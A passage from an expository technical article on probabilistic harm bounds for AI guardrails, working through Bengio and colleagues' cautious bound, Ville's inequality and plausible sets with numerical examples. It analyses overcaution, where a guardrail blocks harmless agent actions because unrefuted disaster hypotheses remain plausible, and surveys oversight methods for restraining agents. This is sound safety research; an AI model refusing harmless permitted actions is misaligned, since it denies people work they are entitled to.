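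One of Schwartz's examples shows why the truth needs positive prior weight. A parameter θ is at least 1 and less than 2. If θ = 1, the observations are uniform between 0 and 1. Otherwise they are uniform between 0 and 2/θ. When θ is close to 2, this range is almost the same as for θ = 1, so no test can reliably separate the two cases. If the truth is θ = 1 and the prior is uniform, the posterior concentrates near 2. It predicts the observations almost perfectly, but its harm estimate is badly wrong if θ = 1 represents a dangerous world and values near 2 represent safe ones. Giving θ = 1 any positive prior weight solves the problem.

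For smooth models with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives a more precise result. Under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Even in these models, Proposition 3.3 does not carry over exactly. Suppose the unknown parameter is the harm probability itself, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After k harms in n trials, the rule reports (k + 1)/(n + 1), the value that maximizes the product of the posterior density and the harm probability. If the true probability is 0.01 and n is 10,000, the reported value is too low whenever k is 99 or less, which happens almost half the time. The error is usually about 0.001 or less and shrinks as data accumulate, but there is no N after which the reported value always stays above the true probability.

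### What the rule adds to averaging

Once the posterior has concentrated on the true hypothesis τ*, the posterior average is accurate too. It differs from the true harm probability by at most 1 − P(τ* | D), the total posterior weight of the wrong hypotheses. Once τ* has more than half of the posterior weight, twice the average is also a valid upper bound, because τ* alone contributes at least half of the true harm probability to the average. The theorem guarantees more than this only while τ* has the highest posterior weight but less than half of the total.

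At this late stage, the cautious rule can be much less accurate than the average. Suppose the true model has a posterior of 0.99 and a harm probability of 0.001, while another model has a posterior of 0.01 and predicts certain harm. The second model has the larger product of posterior and harm probability, so the rule gives an estimate of 1, while the average is about 0.011.

The rule is more useful after fewer observations. The next table returns to the example in which the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^-20 and gains an average of 0.05 nats per observation on its only rival. The true hypothesis assigns an action a 0.5 probability of harm, and the rival assigns it 0.01. The figures assume that the log ratio grows at exactly its average rate.

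| Observations | Posterior of the truth | Posterior average | Largest-product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.998 | 0.499 | 0.5 |

With a refusal threshold of 0.1, a guardrail that uses the rule starts to block the action after about 200 observations, and one that uses the average after about 250. Caution therefore helps by about 50 observations in this example, all of them before the true hypothesis becomes the more probable one at 277. Proposition 3.3 gives no guarantee in that period. The rule is right there only because the dangerous hypothesis is the true one and its harm probability is fifty times the rival's, which offsets its lower posterior. During the first 199 observations, both methods would allow an action that causes harm half the time.

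Bengio and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic and present the result as a template for later work. For safety-critical decisions, they prefer a bound with fewer assumptions.

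## The bound for sequential data

With sequential data, the posterior may never settle on the true hypothesis, but Bengio and colleagues prove a harm bound for this case as well. It holds from the first observation, whereas the i.i.d. bound holds only after an unknown number of observations. However, the sequential bound can fail. The developer chooses a *failure probability*, δ, typically 0.05, and the chance that the bound is ever wrong is at most δ.

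A hypothesis now assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and its prediction for the next observation can depend on all the earlier ones. The class must still be countable, and the true hypothesis, written i*, must still have a positive prior weight P(i*). The hypotheses no longer have to be different distributions over the data, so the class can include two that make the same predictions about everything the system will ever observe and differ only in what they imply about harm.

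The proof rests on a comparison between the true hypothesis's posterior and the wealth of a gambler.

### A gambler's chance of getting rich

A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than its present value. A gambler's wealth in a casino is an example. If a gambler has €1 and bets it all on red at a roulette table, where red comes up with probability 18/37 and doubles the stake, the expected wealth after the spin is 2 × 18/37, or about €0.97. The wealth remains a supermartingale even if the gambler chooses each stake based on all the earlier results. If the odds were even, the expected wealth would stay the same and the wealth would be a martingale.

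Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a gambler ever gets rich. If a supermartingale starts at W₀ and never becomes negative, then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(W ever reaches W₀/δ) ≤ δ

To see why, suppose the gambler starts with €1 and leaves on reaching €16. Leaving is the same as staking nothing from then on, so the expected wealth still cannot exceed €1, however long the game lasts. The wealth is never negative, so 16 times the probability of leaving with €16 is at most 1, which makes that probability at most 1/16, or 0.0625. A gambler who stakes everything on red each time needs four wins in a row, which has probability 0.056. With a fair coin instead of a roulette wheel, the probability is exactly 1/16.

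Ville's inequality limits the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches a target, while the more familiar Markov's inequality gives the same limit for one fixed time. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes Ville's result as an extension of Markov's to an infinite time horizon. The true probability can be below the limit because the wealth can overshoot the target. If the gambler with the fair coin aims for €20 and keeps doubling, the wealth jumps from €16 to €32, so the probability of success is 1/32 instead of the permitted 1/20. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), such overshoot is usually a minor effect and the inequality is "quite tight" in practice.

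Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) traces the inequality's use for comparing hypotheses to Ville, Abraham Wald in 1945 and Herbert Robbins in 1970.

### A floor under the true hypothesis

Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. If that probability is 0.01, W is 100, so a high W means that the system assigns the true hypothesis a low probability. W is a supermartingale (Lemma 4.1 in the Bayesian oracle paper).

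The proof starts from Bayes' rule. Let D be the data so far and z the next observation. Then

P(i* | D, z) = P(i* | D) × P(z | i*, D) / P(z | D)

Here P(z | D) is the posterior average of all the hypotheses' predictions for z. Taking the reciprocal of both sides gives

1 / P(i* | D, z) = [1 / P(i* | D)] × P(z | D) / P(z | i*, D)

The left side is the new W, and the term in brackets is the old one. To find the expected new W, we weight its value for each possible z by the true probability of z, P(z | i*, D), and add. That probability cancels the denominator, leaving the old W times the sum of P(z | D) over every z that can occur under the true hypothesis. The sum is at most 1, so W does not rise on average. The sum is less than 1 only if some hypothesis gives positive probability to an observation that is impossible under the true one.

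In the centrifuge example, the crack hypothesis has a posterior of 0.077 after four slow runs, so W is 12.9. If the rotor is in fact cracked, the machine vibrates on the next run with probability 0.5. Vibration would raise the posterior to 0.186 and lower W to 5.4. If the machine does not vibrate, the posterior falls to 0.049 and W rises to 20.5. W therefore stays at 12.9 on average. The posterior rises to 0.118 on average, because data from a cracked rotor tend to favour the crack hypothesis.

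This calculation does not require successive observations to have the same distribution. If an agent chooses its own actions and all the hypotheses assign the same probability to its choice, that probability cancels in Bayes' rule.

Before any data arrive, W is 1/P(i*). By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 1/(δP(i*)) is at most δ. This is Proposition 4.2, which is easier to read in terms of the posterior:

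with probability at least 1 − δ, P(i* | D) ≥ δ × P(i*) at all times

The hypothesis "cracked" had a prior weight of 0.10. If the rotor is cracked and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the posterior of "cracked" will never fall below 0.005, however many runs the technician makes. Since δ can be as small as we like, the proposition also implies that the posterior of the truth has no chance of shrinking to zero.

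*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) includes a proof that needs no supermartingales. The prior weight of the true hypothesis i* divided by its posterior weight equals P(D) / P(D | i*), where P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over the whole class. For each data sequence at which this ratio first reaches 1/δ, P(D | i*) is at most δP(D). No two of these sequences can both occur, so their values of P(D) add up to at most 1, and their values of P(D | i*) add up to at most δ. The probability under i* that the ratio ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ.

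### One unlucky observation

In general, the floor cannot be much higher. Bengio and colleagues show this with two hypotheses about a sequence of zeros and ones. The first observation is 1 with probability δ under the true hypothesis and with probability 1 under the other. Under both hypotheses, every later observation is a fair coin toss.

Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 0.01 and δ is 0.05. If the first observation is 0, the rival is refuted and the truth's posterior jumps to 1. If it is 1, the posterior becomes

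0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.000505

The floor in Proposition 4.2 is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the posterior has fallen almost to it. The posterior stays at 0.000505 from then on, because the two hypotheses give the same predictions for all later observations. The probability of this outcome is 5 percent, exactly what the proposition allows.

This could not happen with i.i.d. data, because each new observation would be another chance to distinguish the two hypotheses, and the posterior probability of the true one would eventually recover from any bad start. With sequential data, the informative event may occur only once.

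### A bound that can exceed 1

The floor leads directly to a bound on harm. By Proposition 4.2, P(i* | D) / (δP(i*)) is at least 1, so multiplying the true harm probability by it cannot make that probability smaller:

P(H = 1 | x, i*, D) ≤ P(i* | D) × P(H = 1 | x, i*, D) / (δP(i*))

The product in the numerator involves the unknown true hypothesis. But it cannot be larger than the largest such product in the class, which the system can calculate. Replacing it gives Proposition 4.3. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and in every context x,

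P(H = 1 | x, i*, D) ≤ [largest value over all i of P(i | D) × P(H = 1 | x, i, D)] / (δP(i*))

This resembles the largest-product rule for i.i.d. data, but here the estimate includes the product itself, divided by a number that can be very small. For the two chemicals in the warehouse, with posteriors of 0.6 for inert, 0.3 for irritant and 0.1 for explosive, the largest product is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If each hypothesis has a prior weight of one third and δ is 0.05, the divisor is 0.0167 and the bound is 3, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

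More data cannot completely solve the problem. Even when the posterior has converged to the truth, the bound is still 1/(δP(i*)) times the true harm probability. That factor is 60 in this example, and it would be 20 million with a prior weight of one in a million. Bengio and colleagues call Proposition 4.3 the weak bound and recommend a different one.

### The plausible set

The stronger bound uses the floor only to decide which hypotheses to consider, and then takes their harm probabilities as they are. It uses the plausible set S with threshold α from the warehouse example. In symbols, the hypothesis in place n of the ranking by posterior belongs to S if

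P(nth | D) ≥ α × [P(1st | D) + P(2nd | D) + … + P(nth | D)]

The set has at most 1/α members. The nth-ranked hypothesis is no more probable than any ranked above it, so its probability is at most 1/n of the sum in brackets. As Cohen and colleagues note in their proof for imitation learning, this excludes every hypothesis with n greater than 1/α. With α = 0.001, the system needs to compare at most a thousand harm probabilities, even if the class is infinite.

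Proposition 4.4 states that if α is less than δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is in S at all times. This holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δP(i*), so it is always greater than α. The sum in brackets is at most 1, so α times the sum is at most α, and the true hypothesis passes the test. Cohen and colleagues had proved an earlier form of this result for models of a human demonstrator.

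Proposition 4.5, the main harm bound, follows at once. If the true hypothesis is in S, its harm probability is among those the system compares. So if α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and in every context x,

P(H = 1 | x, i*, D) ≤ maximum over i in S of P(H = 1 | x, i, D)

Unlike the weak bound, this one cannot exceed 1. In the warehouse, δP(i*) is 0.0167, so α = 0.016 is low enough. All three hypotheses pass the test and the bound is 0.5.

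A simpler version of the set contains every hypothesis whose posterior is at least α, without any ranking. The paper doesn't state this version as a numbered result, but it follows easily from the proof. The argument for Proposition 4.4 shows that the true hypothesis's posterior stays above α, so the same guarantee holds. Every member of the simpler set also passes the ranked test, so the maximum over the simpler set is never higher than the maximum over the ranked set and may be lower. Lattimore and colleagues had already used a set of this kind in 2013 to bound prediction errors rather than harm. They kept each hypothesis whose posterior had never fallen below δ times the truth's prior weight.

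The ranked set is never empty, and it has the practical advantage of depending only on the ratios between posteriors. A system that can find the most probable hypotheses can apply the test without adding up the weights of the entire class, which the simple cut-off requires. However, an empty set under the simple cut-off is a useful warning, because it means that the posterior of every hypothesis, including the true one, is below α. If α is less than δP(i*), either an event with probability at most δ has occurred or the true hypothesis was never in the class.

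### Comparing each hypothesis with its own prior

Both versions depend on P(i*), which developers usually don't know. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) avoids this by keeping every hypothesis whose posterior is more than δ times its prior weight. By the argument for Proposition 4.2, the true hypothesis stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever its prior weight.

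One example is an urn with 650 green and 350 red balls. Each draw removes a ball and so changes the odds for the next one, which makes the data sequential. The hypotheses are the possible numbers of green balls. In one simulation, 61 draws were enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that most of the balls were green. A very inaccurate prior made the confidence sets wider but did not invalidate the guarantee.

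The same set would give a valid harm bound, but the bound could be useless for a large class. Suppose the class contains a hypothesis that has matched the truth so far and predicts that the next action will cause a disaster. Its posterior has changed by the same factor as the truth's, so it stays in the set whenever the truth does, even if its prior weight is one in a trillion. A class of all computer programs contains such a hypothesis for almost any action. The threshold α excludes most such hypotheses because it compares posteriors with a fixed standard, so a hypothesis with a tiny prior weight is included only if the data raise its posterior enough to meet that standard.

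### One failure probability for every moment and every action

Like the i.i.d. bound, Proposition 4.5 covers every action at once, because it can fail only if the posterior probability of the true model falls too low, which depends on the data and not on the action. The same δ also covers every time step, from the first observation on.

Ordinary statistical tests become unreliable if the analyst checks the data repeatedly and stops when the result looks good. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that a guarantee for all times at once is equivalent to one that holds at any stopping time, including one chosen by looking at the data. A developer can therefore monitor the bound continuously, pause the agent and resume later without recalculating δ.

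The disadvantage is that the bound can fail repeatedly in the same system. In the example with the unlucky first observation, suppose the true hypothesis gives an action a harm probability of 0.5 and the rival gives it 0.01. If the developer sets α at 0.001, the unlucky observation permanently removes the truth from the plausible set, and the guardrail underestimates the action's risk every time the agent proposes it. So δ describes the chance of failure over the system's whole life, not the share of actions for which the bound fails. At δ = 0.05, up to about 50 of a thousand systems with independent data might fail, but a thousand copies that learn from the same data would all succeed or fail together.

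### What the average can guarantee

The posterior average also has a worst-case guarantee, which is the other elementary consequence of Proposition 4.2. The average is a sum over hypotheses, and one of its terms is the posterior of the truth times the true harm probability. No term is negative, so the average is at least as large as this one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior in that term is always at least δP(i*), and therefore

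P(H = 1 | x, i*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, D) / (δP(i*))

Lattimore and colleagues take the same step for prediction error, dividing an average over the hypotheses by δ times the truth's prior weight.

This bound is never tighter than the one in Proposition 4.3, because the sum of the products is at least as large as the largest product. The next table compares the bounds for the warehouse, with equal prior weights and δ = 0.05. As the posterior probability of the explosive hypothesis falls, the inert hypothesis stays twice as probable as the irritant one.

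| Posterior of explosive | Average, divided by δP(i*) | Largest product, divided by δP(i*) | Plausible set, α = 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.0005 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The plausible set gives the lowest bound in every row. If we use the simple cut-off at δP(i*), every hypothesis in the set has a posterior of at least δP(i*), so dividing the product of its posterior and harm probability by δP(i*) gives at least its harm probability. The weak bound can therefore never be lower than the highest harm probability in the set.

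A developer who prefers to average could still get a guarantee by lowering the refusal threshold. To ensure that the true harm probability of an allowed action is at most 0.1, the guardrail would have to refuse whenever the average exceeds 0.1 × 0.0167, or about 0.0017. It would then never allow the agent to store the chemicals together, because even if the data proved them inert, the average would be 0.01, six times the limit.

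### Small total error, one large mistake

Averaging has a much better guarantee if what matters is the total error over time. Ray Solomonoff proved the original result in 1978, and Marcus Hutter later extended it. At each step, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the next observation and the posterior average's prediction. The expected sum of these errors over the whole future, however long, is at most

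ln(1 / P(i*))

Lattimore and colleagues give a short proof. The expected errors up to any time sum to the expected value of ln [P(D | i*) / P(D)], where D is the data up to then. The average P(D) includes the true hypothesis with weight P(i*), so it is at least P(i*) × P(D | i*), and the ratio is at most 1/P(i*).

If the truth has a prior weight of 0.01, the total is at most 4.6 nats. If its prior weight is 2^-20, about one in a million, the total is at most 13.9 nats. Over a billion observations, the predictions must therefore be almost perfect almost all the time. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* lists similar limits for other measures of error, including squared error. Lattimore and colleagues cite a bound that holds with high probability, not just on average, for the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. With probability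 at least 1 − δ, its total is at most ln(1/P(i*)) + 2 ln(1/δ), which is 10.6 for a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

By comparison, a system that relies on the single most probable hypothesis can have a total error on the order of 1/P(i*), according to Cohen and colleagues. For a prior weight of 0.01, that is about 100 instead of 4.6, and for 2^-20 it is about a million instead of 14.

But a small total can consist of one disastrous error. Suppose a chemical plant has run normally for a million steps, and two hypotheses have made identical predictions throughout. The true one, with a prior weight of 0.01, predicts that opening a certain valve will cause an explosion, while the other, with a weight of 0.99, predicts that nothing will happen. The data have not changed these weights, so the posterior average gives the explosion a probability of 0.01, and the agent opens the valve and causes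 it.

The average made no error in the first million steps. On the last step, it gave a probability of 0.01 to the destruction of the plant, which was certain. This error of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, is exactly the total that the theorem allows. A guardrail that used the average with a refusal threshold of 0.1 would have allowed the action. With δ = 0.05 and α just below 0.0005, the plausible set would have included the true hypothesis, so the cautious bound would have been 1.

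The theorem also counts only errors about observations that occur. A refused action has no observed outcome, so the estimate that led to the refusal never enters the total. Proposition 4.5 covers every action under consideration, whether or not the agent takes it.

Solomonoff's bound applies to the exact posterior average, which a trained model can only approximate. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure the approximation error by η, the model's expected log loss above the minimum when the true world is drawn from the prior. They prove that in a world with prior weight P(i*), the approximation adds at most on the order of η/P(i*) to the total squared error, and that this limit is the best possible up to a constant factor.

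Their construction shows that a small gap in expected log loss can accompany a large error in the true world. For example, an opening sequence of zeros and ones might have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the exact average but be certain in the true world, where every observation is predetermined. If the model's next 1,000 predictions after this opening are replaced with coin tosses, the expected log loss rises by at most 0.1 bits, because the opening is so rare in training. In the true world, each of those predictions adds 0.5 to the squared error, for a total of 500. If worlds are drawn at random from the prior, the expected extra error is only of the order of η, so the model would do very well in a test that averages over them. The harm bounds in Propositions 4.3 and 4.5 also assume exact posteriors, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors on these bounds as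 an open problem.

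## The plausibility threshold and overcaution

The bound for sequential data holds only if the plausibility threshold α is less than δP(i*), the failure probability multiplied by the true hypothesis's prior weight. The designer chooses δ but usually doesn't know P(i*), because the true hypothesis is unknown. If α is too high, the theorem does not guarantee the bound. If α is too low, the plausible set includes far-fetched hypotheses that predict disaster, so the cautious bound far exceeds the true harm probability and the guardrail blocks harmless actions. This error is called *overcaution*.

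### Guessing the truth's prior weight

The designer has to assume a minimum, p, for the prior weight of the true hypothesis and set α below δp. Choosing p is easy if the class contains 1,024 hypotheses with equal prior weights, because the true one must have a weight of 1/1,024. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. An α of 0.01 is too large to guarantee anything, because the theorem requires δ to be greater than α/P(i*), which here is about 10, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

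The minimum is much harder to guess if the prior favours simple hypotheses, as it does in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Suppose the prior weight halves with each bit of description and the true hypothesis takes 100 bits. Its prior weight is then 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31, and with δ = 0.01, α must be below about 8 × 10^-33. A realistic model of the world would take far more than 100 bits, which is only about 12 characters of text, so the threshold would have to be far lower.

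The length of a description also depends on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for choosing one. For their imitation learner, they recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below the truth's prior weight, and they accept that designers will have to estimate that weight.

### How many hypotheses the set can hold

A low α allows many hypotheses into the plausible set. The ranking limits the set to 1/α members, and an inequality that Bengio and colleagues use to show that the set is finite gives a tighter limit once one hypothesis dominates.

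Let S_n be the total posterior of the n most probable hypotheses. The nth hypothesis belongs to the set if its own posterior, S_n − S_(n−1), is at least α × S_n. Rearranging gives

S_n ≥ S_(n−1) / (1 − α)

Each new member therefore multiplies the total by at least 1/(1 − α). If one hypothesis fails the test, all those ranked below it fail too, so a set with N members consists of the top N. Their total posterior is at least P(1st | D) / (1 − α)^(N−1), and it cannot exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives

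N ≤ 1 + ln(1 / P(1st | D)) / ln(1 / (1 − α))

With α = 0.001, the set has at most 693 members if the leading hypothesis has half of the posterior, 106 if it has 90 percent and 11 if it has 99 percent. With α = 8 × 10^-33, the set could still have about 10^30 members even if the leading hypothesis has 99 percent, more than any computer could list. Overcaution depends less on the size of the set than on its most extreme member, because a single member that predicts certain harm raises the cautious bound to 1.

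### When the data are informative

If the data can distinguish a false hypothesis from the truth, a lower α only delays the false hypothesis's removal from the set. Once the truth has most of the posterior, the false hypothesis leaves the set when its posterior falls below about α. If each observation favours the truth by 0.05 nats on average, dividing α by ten delays the removal by ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 observations.

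Cohen and colleagues give a toy example in which an imitator with a very low α rarely has to ask for help. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, and the imitator tries to take over the work. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, and the agent says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives 3^12, or about half a million, possible models of the agent. The imitator acts alone only to the extent that its plausible models agree, and otherwise asks the agent. With α = 10^-14, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever left because of bad recommendations.

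A rough calculation explains the number. Each answer provides an average of 0.23 nats of evidence for distinguishing a probability of 1/3 from one of 2/3. Reducing a rival's posterior to 10^-14 of the truth's takes 32 nats, or about 140 answers per client and 420 in total. Making α ten million times higher would only halve the number of answers needed.

The imitator learns quickly because it asks for help exactly when its models disagree, but a guardrail gets no such evidence about the actions it refuses.

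### A disaster that the data cannot refute

Suppose the valve in the chemical plant is harmless this time. The true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe. Its false twin is the same program with one extra clause saying that the plant will explode if anyone opens the valve. If the clause takes k bits, the twin's prior weight is 2^-k times that of the true hypothesis. Nobody has ever opened the valve, so the ratio of the two hypotheses' posteriors stays the same however long the plant's records become.

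With δ = 0.01, α is about 8 × 10^-33, or 2^-106.6. Once the truth has at least half of the posterior, the twin has at least 2^-(k+1), so it stays in the plausible set for any disaster that takes k ≤ 105 bits to describe. Since the twin predicts certain harm, the cautious bound is then 1 and the guardrail always blocks opening the valve.

More data can even bring twins into the set. A twin with a 50-bit clause has a prior weight of 2^-150, far below α. As the data rule out the truth's other rivals, the truth's posterior rises from 2^-100 towards 1, and the twin's rises with it to about 2^-50. The guardrail is no less cautious before this happens, because the early set contains similar twins of simpler, false hypotheses.

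Opening the valve once would refute this twin, but not a twin that predicts an explosion at some later opening. After a million safe openings, a clause that singles out the next one needs about 20 bits to encode its number and a few more for the rest. In a class that contains all programs, every action is untried in this sense, because nobody has yet taken it at this moment.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that averaging can have the same problem if the prior is bad enough. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that averages over all computable environments. Their "dogmatic prior" gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The agent never deviates, so this environment keeps its weight. If the weight is 99 percent, any deviation is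 worth at most 1 percent of the maximum reward, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. A later version of the proof, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), pairs every environment with a copy that gives zero reward forever after a deviation.

The average becomes this cautious only if the prior gives the punishing environments a very large weight. A single twin above α has the same effect on the cautious bound, and ordinary simplicity priors put many twins above α.

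### Safety against usefulness

Some of this overcaution is unavoidable for any rule with the same kind of guarantee. Suppose a guardrail computes an upper bound on harm that is valid with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the truth's prior weight is at least p. Suppose the twin's prior weight is also at least p. If the twin were true, the bound would have to be 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. But the guardrail uses only the data, which have the same distribution whether the twin is true or false, so the bound must be 1 just as often when the valve is harmless.

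The argument does not apply to twins with prior weights below p. The designer can remove these without weakening the guarantee, because assuming that the truth's prior weight is at least p already implies that no hypothesis with a lower weight is true. The table shows the effect for a true hypothesis of 100 bits that has at least half of the posterior, with δ = 0.01. The maximum length that the designer assumes for the truth fixes both p and α.

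| Assumed maximum length of the truth | α just below | Longest surviving disaster clause, using α alone | Longest surviving clause after removing light hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 8 × 10^-27 | 85 bits, but no guarantee | none, but the truth is removed too |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10^-33 | 105 bits | none |
| 110 bits | 8 × 10^-36 | 115 bits | 10 bits |
| 150 bits | 7 × 10^-48 | 155 bits | 50 bits |
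| 1,000 bits | 9 × 10^-304 | 1,005 bits | 900 bits |

Removing low-weight hypotheses solves the problem only if the designer guesses the length of the true hypothesis almost exactly. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too high, each extra bit admits twins with clauses one bit longer, and there can be up to twice as many of these clauses as there were at the previous length.

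Most of the overcaution comes from not knowing the truth's prior weight, and demanding a smaller failure probability δ adds comparatively little. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 divides α by 100. Without the extra rule, this admits disaster clauses about 7 bits longer; with the rule, the maximum length doesn't change. Rivals that can be distinguished from the truth at 0.05 nats per observation stay in the set for about 92 more observations.

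Methods that need no minimum prior weight, such as the one from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, keep false twins of any length. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes a set that also keeps them. The set includes every hypothesis whose likelihood is at least δ times that of a series of predictions made before each observation. A twin has the same likelihood as the truth, so the set includes the twin whenever it includes the truth.

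Removing every twin would also remove useful protection. In Cohen and Hutter's proof, a twin that predicts zero reward after an unprecedented event keeps their pessimistic agent from causing that event. Their limit on the failure probability is (1 − β)/(cP(i*)), where β is the share of the posterior that the agent considers and c is the twin's prior weight divided by the true model's. If the event takes 20 bits to describe, c is about one in a million, so 1 − β must be a million times smaller than if c were 1 to give the same limit.

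### Changing the prior

A stronger penalty on complexity hardly helps, because it makes the truth less probable along with its twins. Suppose each bit divides the prior weight by four instead of two. The twin's posterior is now 4^-k times the truth's, but the truth's own prior weight has fallen from 2^-100 to 2^-200 (ignoring the constant that makes the weights add up to one), and α must fall with it. The longest surviving clause shrinks only from 105 bits to 102.

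A more promising approach is to penalise or exclude unexplained exceptions. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design for a disinterested predictor requires every future event to have the same causal mechanism as some past event. This formalises the assumption that causal laws do not change over time. It would exclude a twin in which the valve follows one law for a million openings and a different one afterwards.

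However, past data test a mechanism only under conditions that have occurred. A law that makes the valve explode above a certain pressure could have governed every past opening without an explosion if the pressure was always lower. Such a twin satisfies the requirement, as it should, because many real accidents happen this way. If the requirement excludes the true hypothesis, realizability fails and the harm bound is no longer guaranteed.

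Cohen and Hutter suggest raising the truth's prior weight instead. If a trusted mentor chooses the agent's first actions, the posterior at the end of this period can serve as the new prior. Suppose the truth's weight has risen to one half by then. With δ = 0.01, an α just below 0.005 is enough, and only twins with clauses shorter than about 7 bits remain.

This is a large improvement over 105 bits, but the new threshold is safe only if the truth contains no complicated exception that the mentor's actions failed to reveal, an assumption that cannot be tested with the mentor's data. If the plant does contain a hidden danger that takes 20 bits to describe, the true hypothesis is the one with the extra clause. Its weight after the supervised period is at most about one in a million, so an α of 0.005 excludes it.

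### Evidence from safer sources

Data can remove a twin if they come from a situation where the two hypotheses make different predictions. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy for bad priors, but if the action might be catastrophic, trying it is what a guardrail is supposed to prevent. The plant's operators could instead get the data from a simulator or a small test rig.

Suppose a simulated opening ends in an explosion with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it is not. Each run without an explosion then divides the ratio of the twin's posterior to the truth's by about ten. The operators need 27 such runs, all independent, for a twin with a 20-bit clause to fall from one in a million to below 8 × 10^-33. That is feasible, but far fewer runs would be enough for a guardrail that uses the average.

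Another twin might include the condition that the simulator is wrong about this valve. No number of simulations can refute that twin, though the extra condition makes its description longer. Records from other plants have a similar effect. If 63 identical plants have opened the valve safely, a twin must specify the remaining plant as the exception, which takes about 6 bits when all 64 are equally likely. This makes the twin 64 times less probable but uses only 6 of the 105 available bits. Indirect evidence therefore lowers the average much more easily than it lowers the cautious bound.

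### Adjusting the threshold by experience

A designer could also adjust α during use, lowering it after harm and raising it after safe actions. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use this method to set how strongly an agent's overseers can restrain it. With a target loss rate of 1 percent, one loss raises caution as much as 99 safe steps lower it. The long-run average loss then stays at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as the most cautious settings are safe.

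The method needs no prior and no guess about the true model's weight, so twins that never come true gradually lose influence. But its guarantee covers the average loss over many actions, while the harm bound covers each action separately. The method also has to observe losses to learn from them. Limiting losses to one per hundred steps may be acceptable when a loss is a broken software test, but it is useless when a single loss destroys the plant.

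### Theorems that limit overcaution

A few results show that caution fades under certain conditions. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for the models covering any fixed share of the posterior, such as 95 percent, all predictions about what will happen under the policy the agent actually follows eventually match the truth. Overcaution about familiar behaviour therefore eventually disappears. The theorem gives no rate, and it does not cover actions the agent never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that their imitator's probability of asking for help converges to zero, because each request produces evidence about the point on which its models disagree.

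Recent work on guardrails has concentrated on limiting harm instead. *CIVeX* (2026) checks actions proposed by language-model agents against several candidate causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what). It allows an action only if, under every graph, a lower confidence limit on the action's benefit is at least zero. If one of the graphs is correct, the probability of carrying out a harmful action stays below a chosen level. This holds for any number of graphs and requires no prior weights on them. But each additional graph can only make the rule stricter, and the guarantee does not limit how many beneficial actions the rule blocks.

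Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first on their list of open problems. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help, but they do not prove a limit on how much the guardrail would hamper the agent.

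## Ambiguity aversion and the rules between average and worst case

Much of the cautious bound's overcaution comes from ignoring how probable a hypothesis is once it is in the plausible set. Economists have developed less drastic rules that give extra weight to bad possibilities but still account for their plausibility. These rules grew out of a debate about whether it is reasonable to prefer known odds to unknown ones.

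### Choices that no single probability explains

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the *minimax* rule, which picks the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss across all the distributions that might be true. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a 1950 passage in which Wald called the rule reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

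Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that people whose choices obey certain axioms act as if they assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected utility, so his theory does not allow for an unknown prior. The most important axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, is that if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them.

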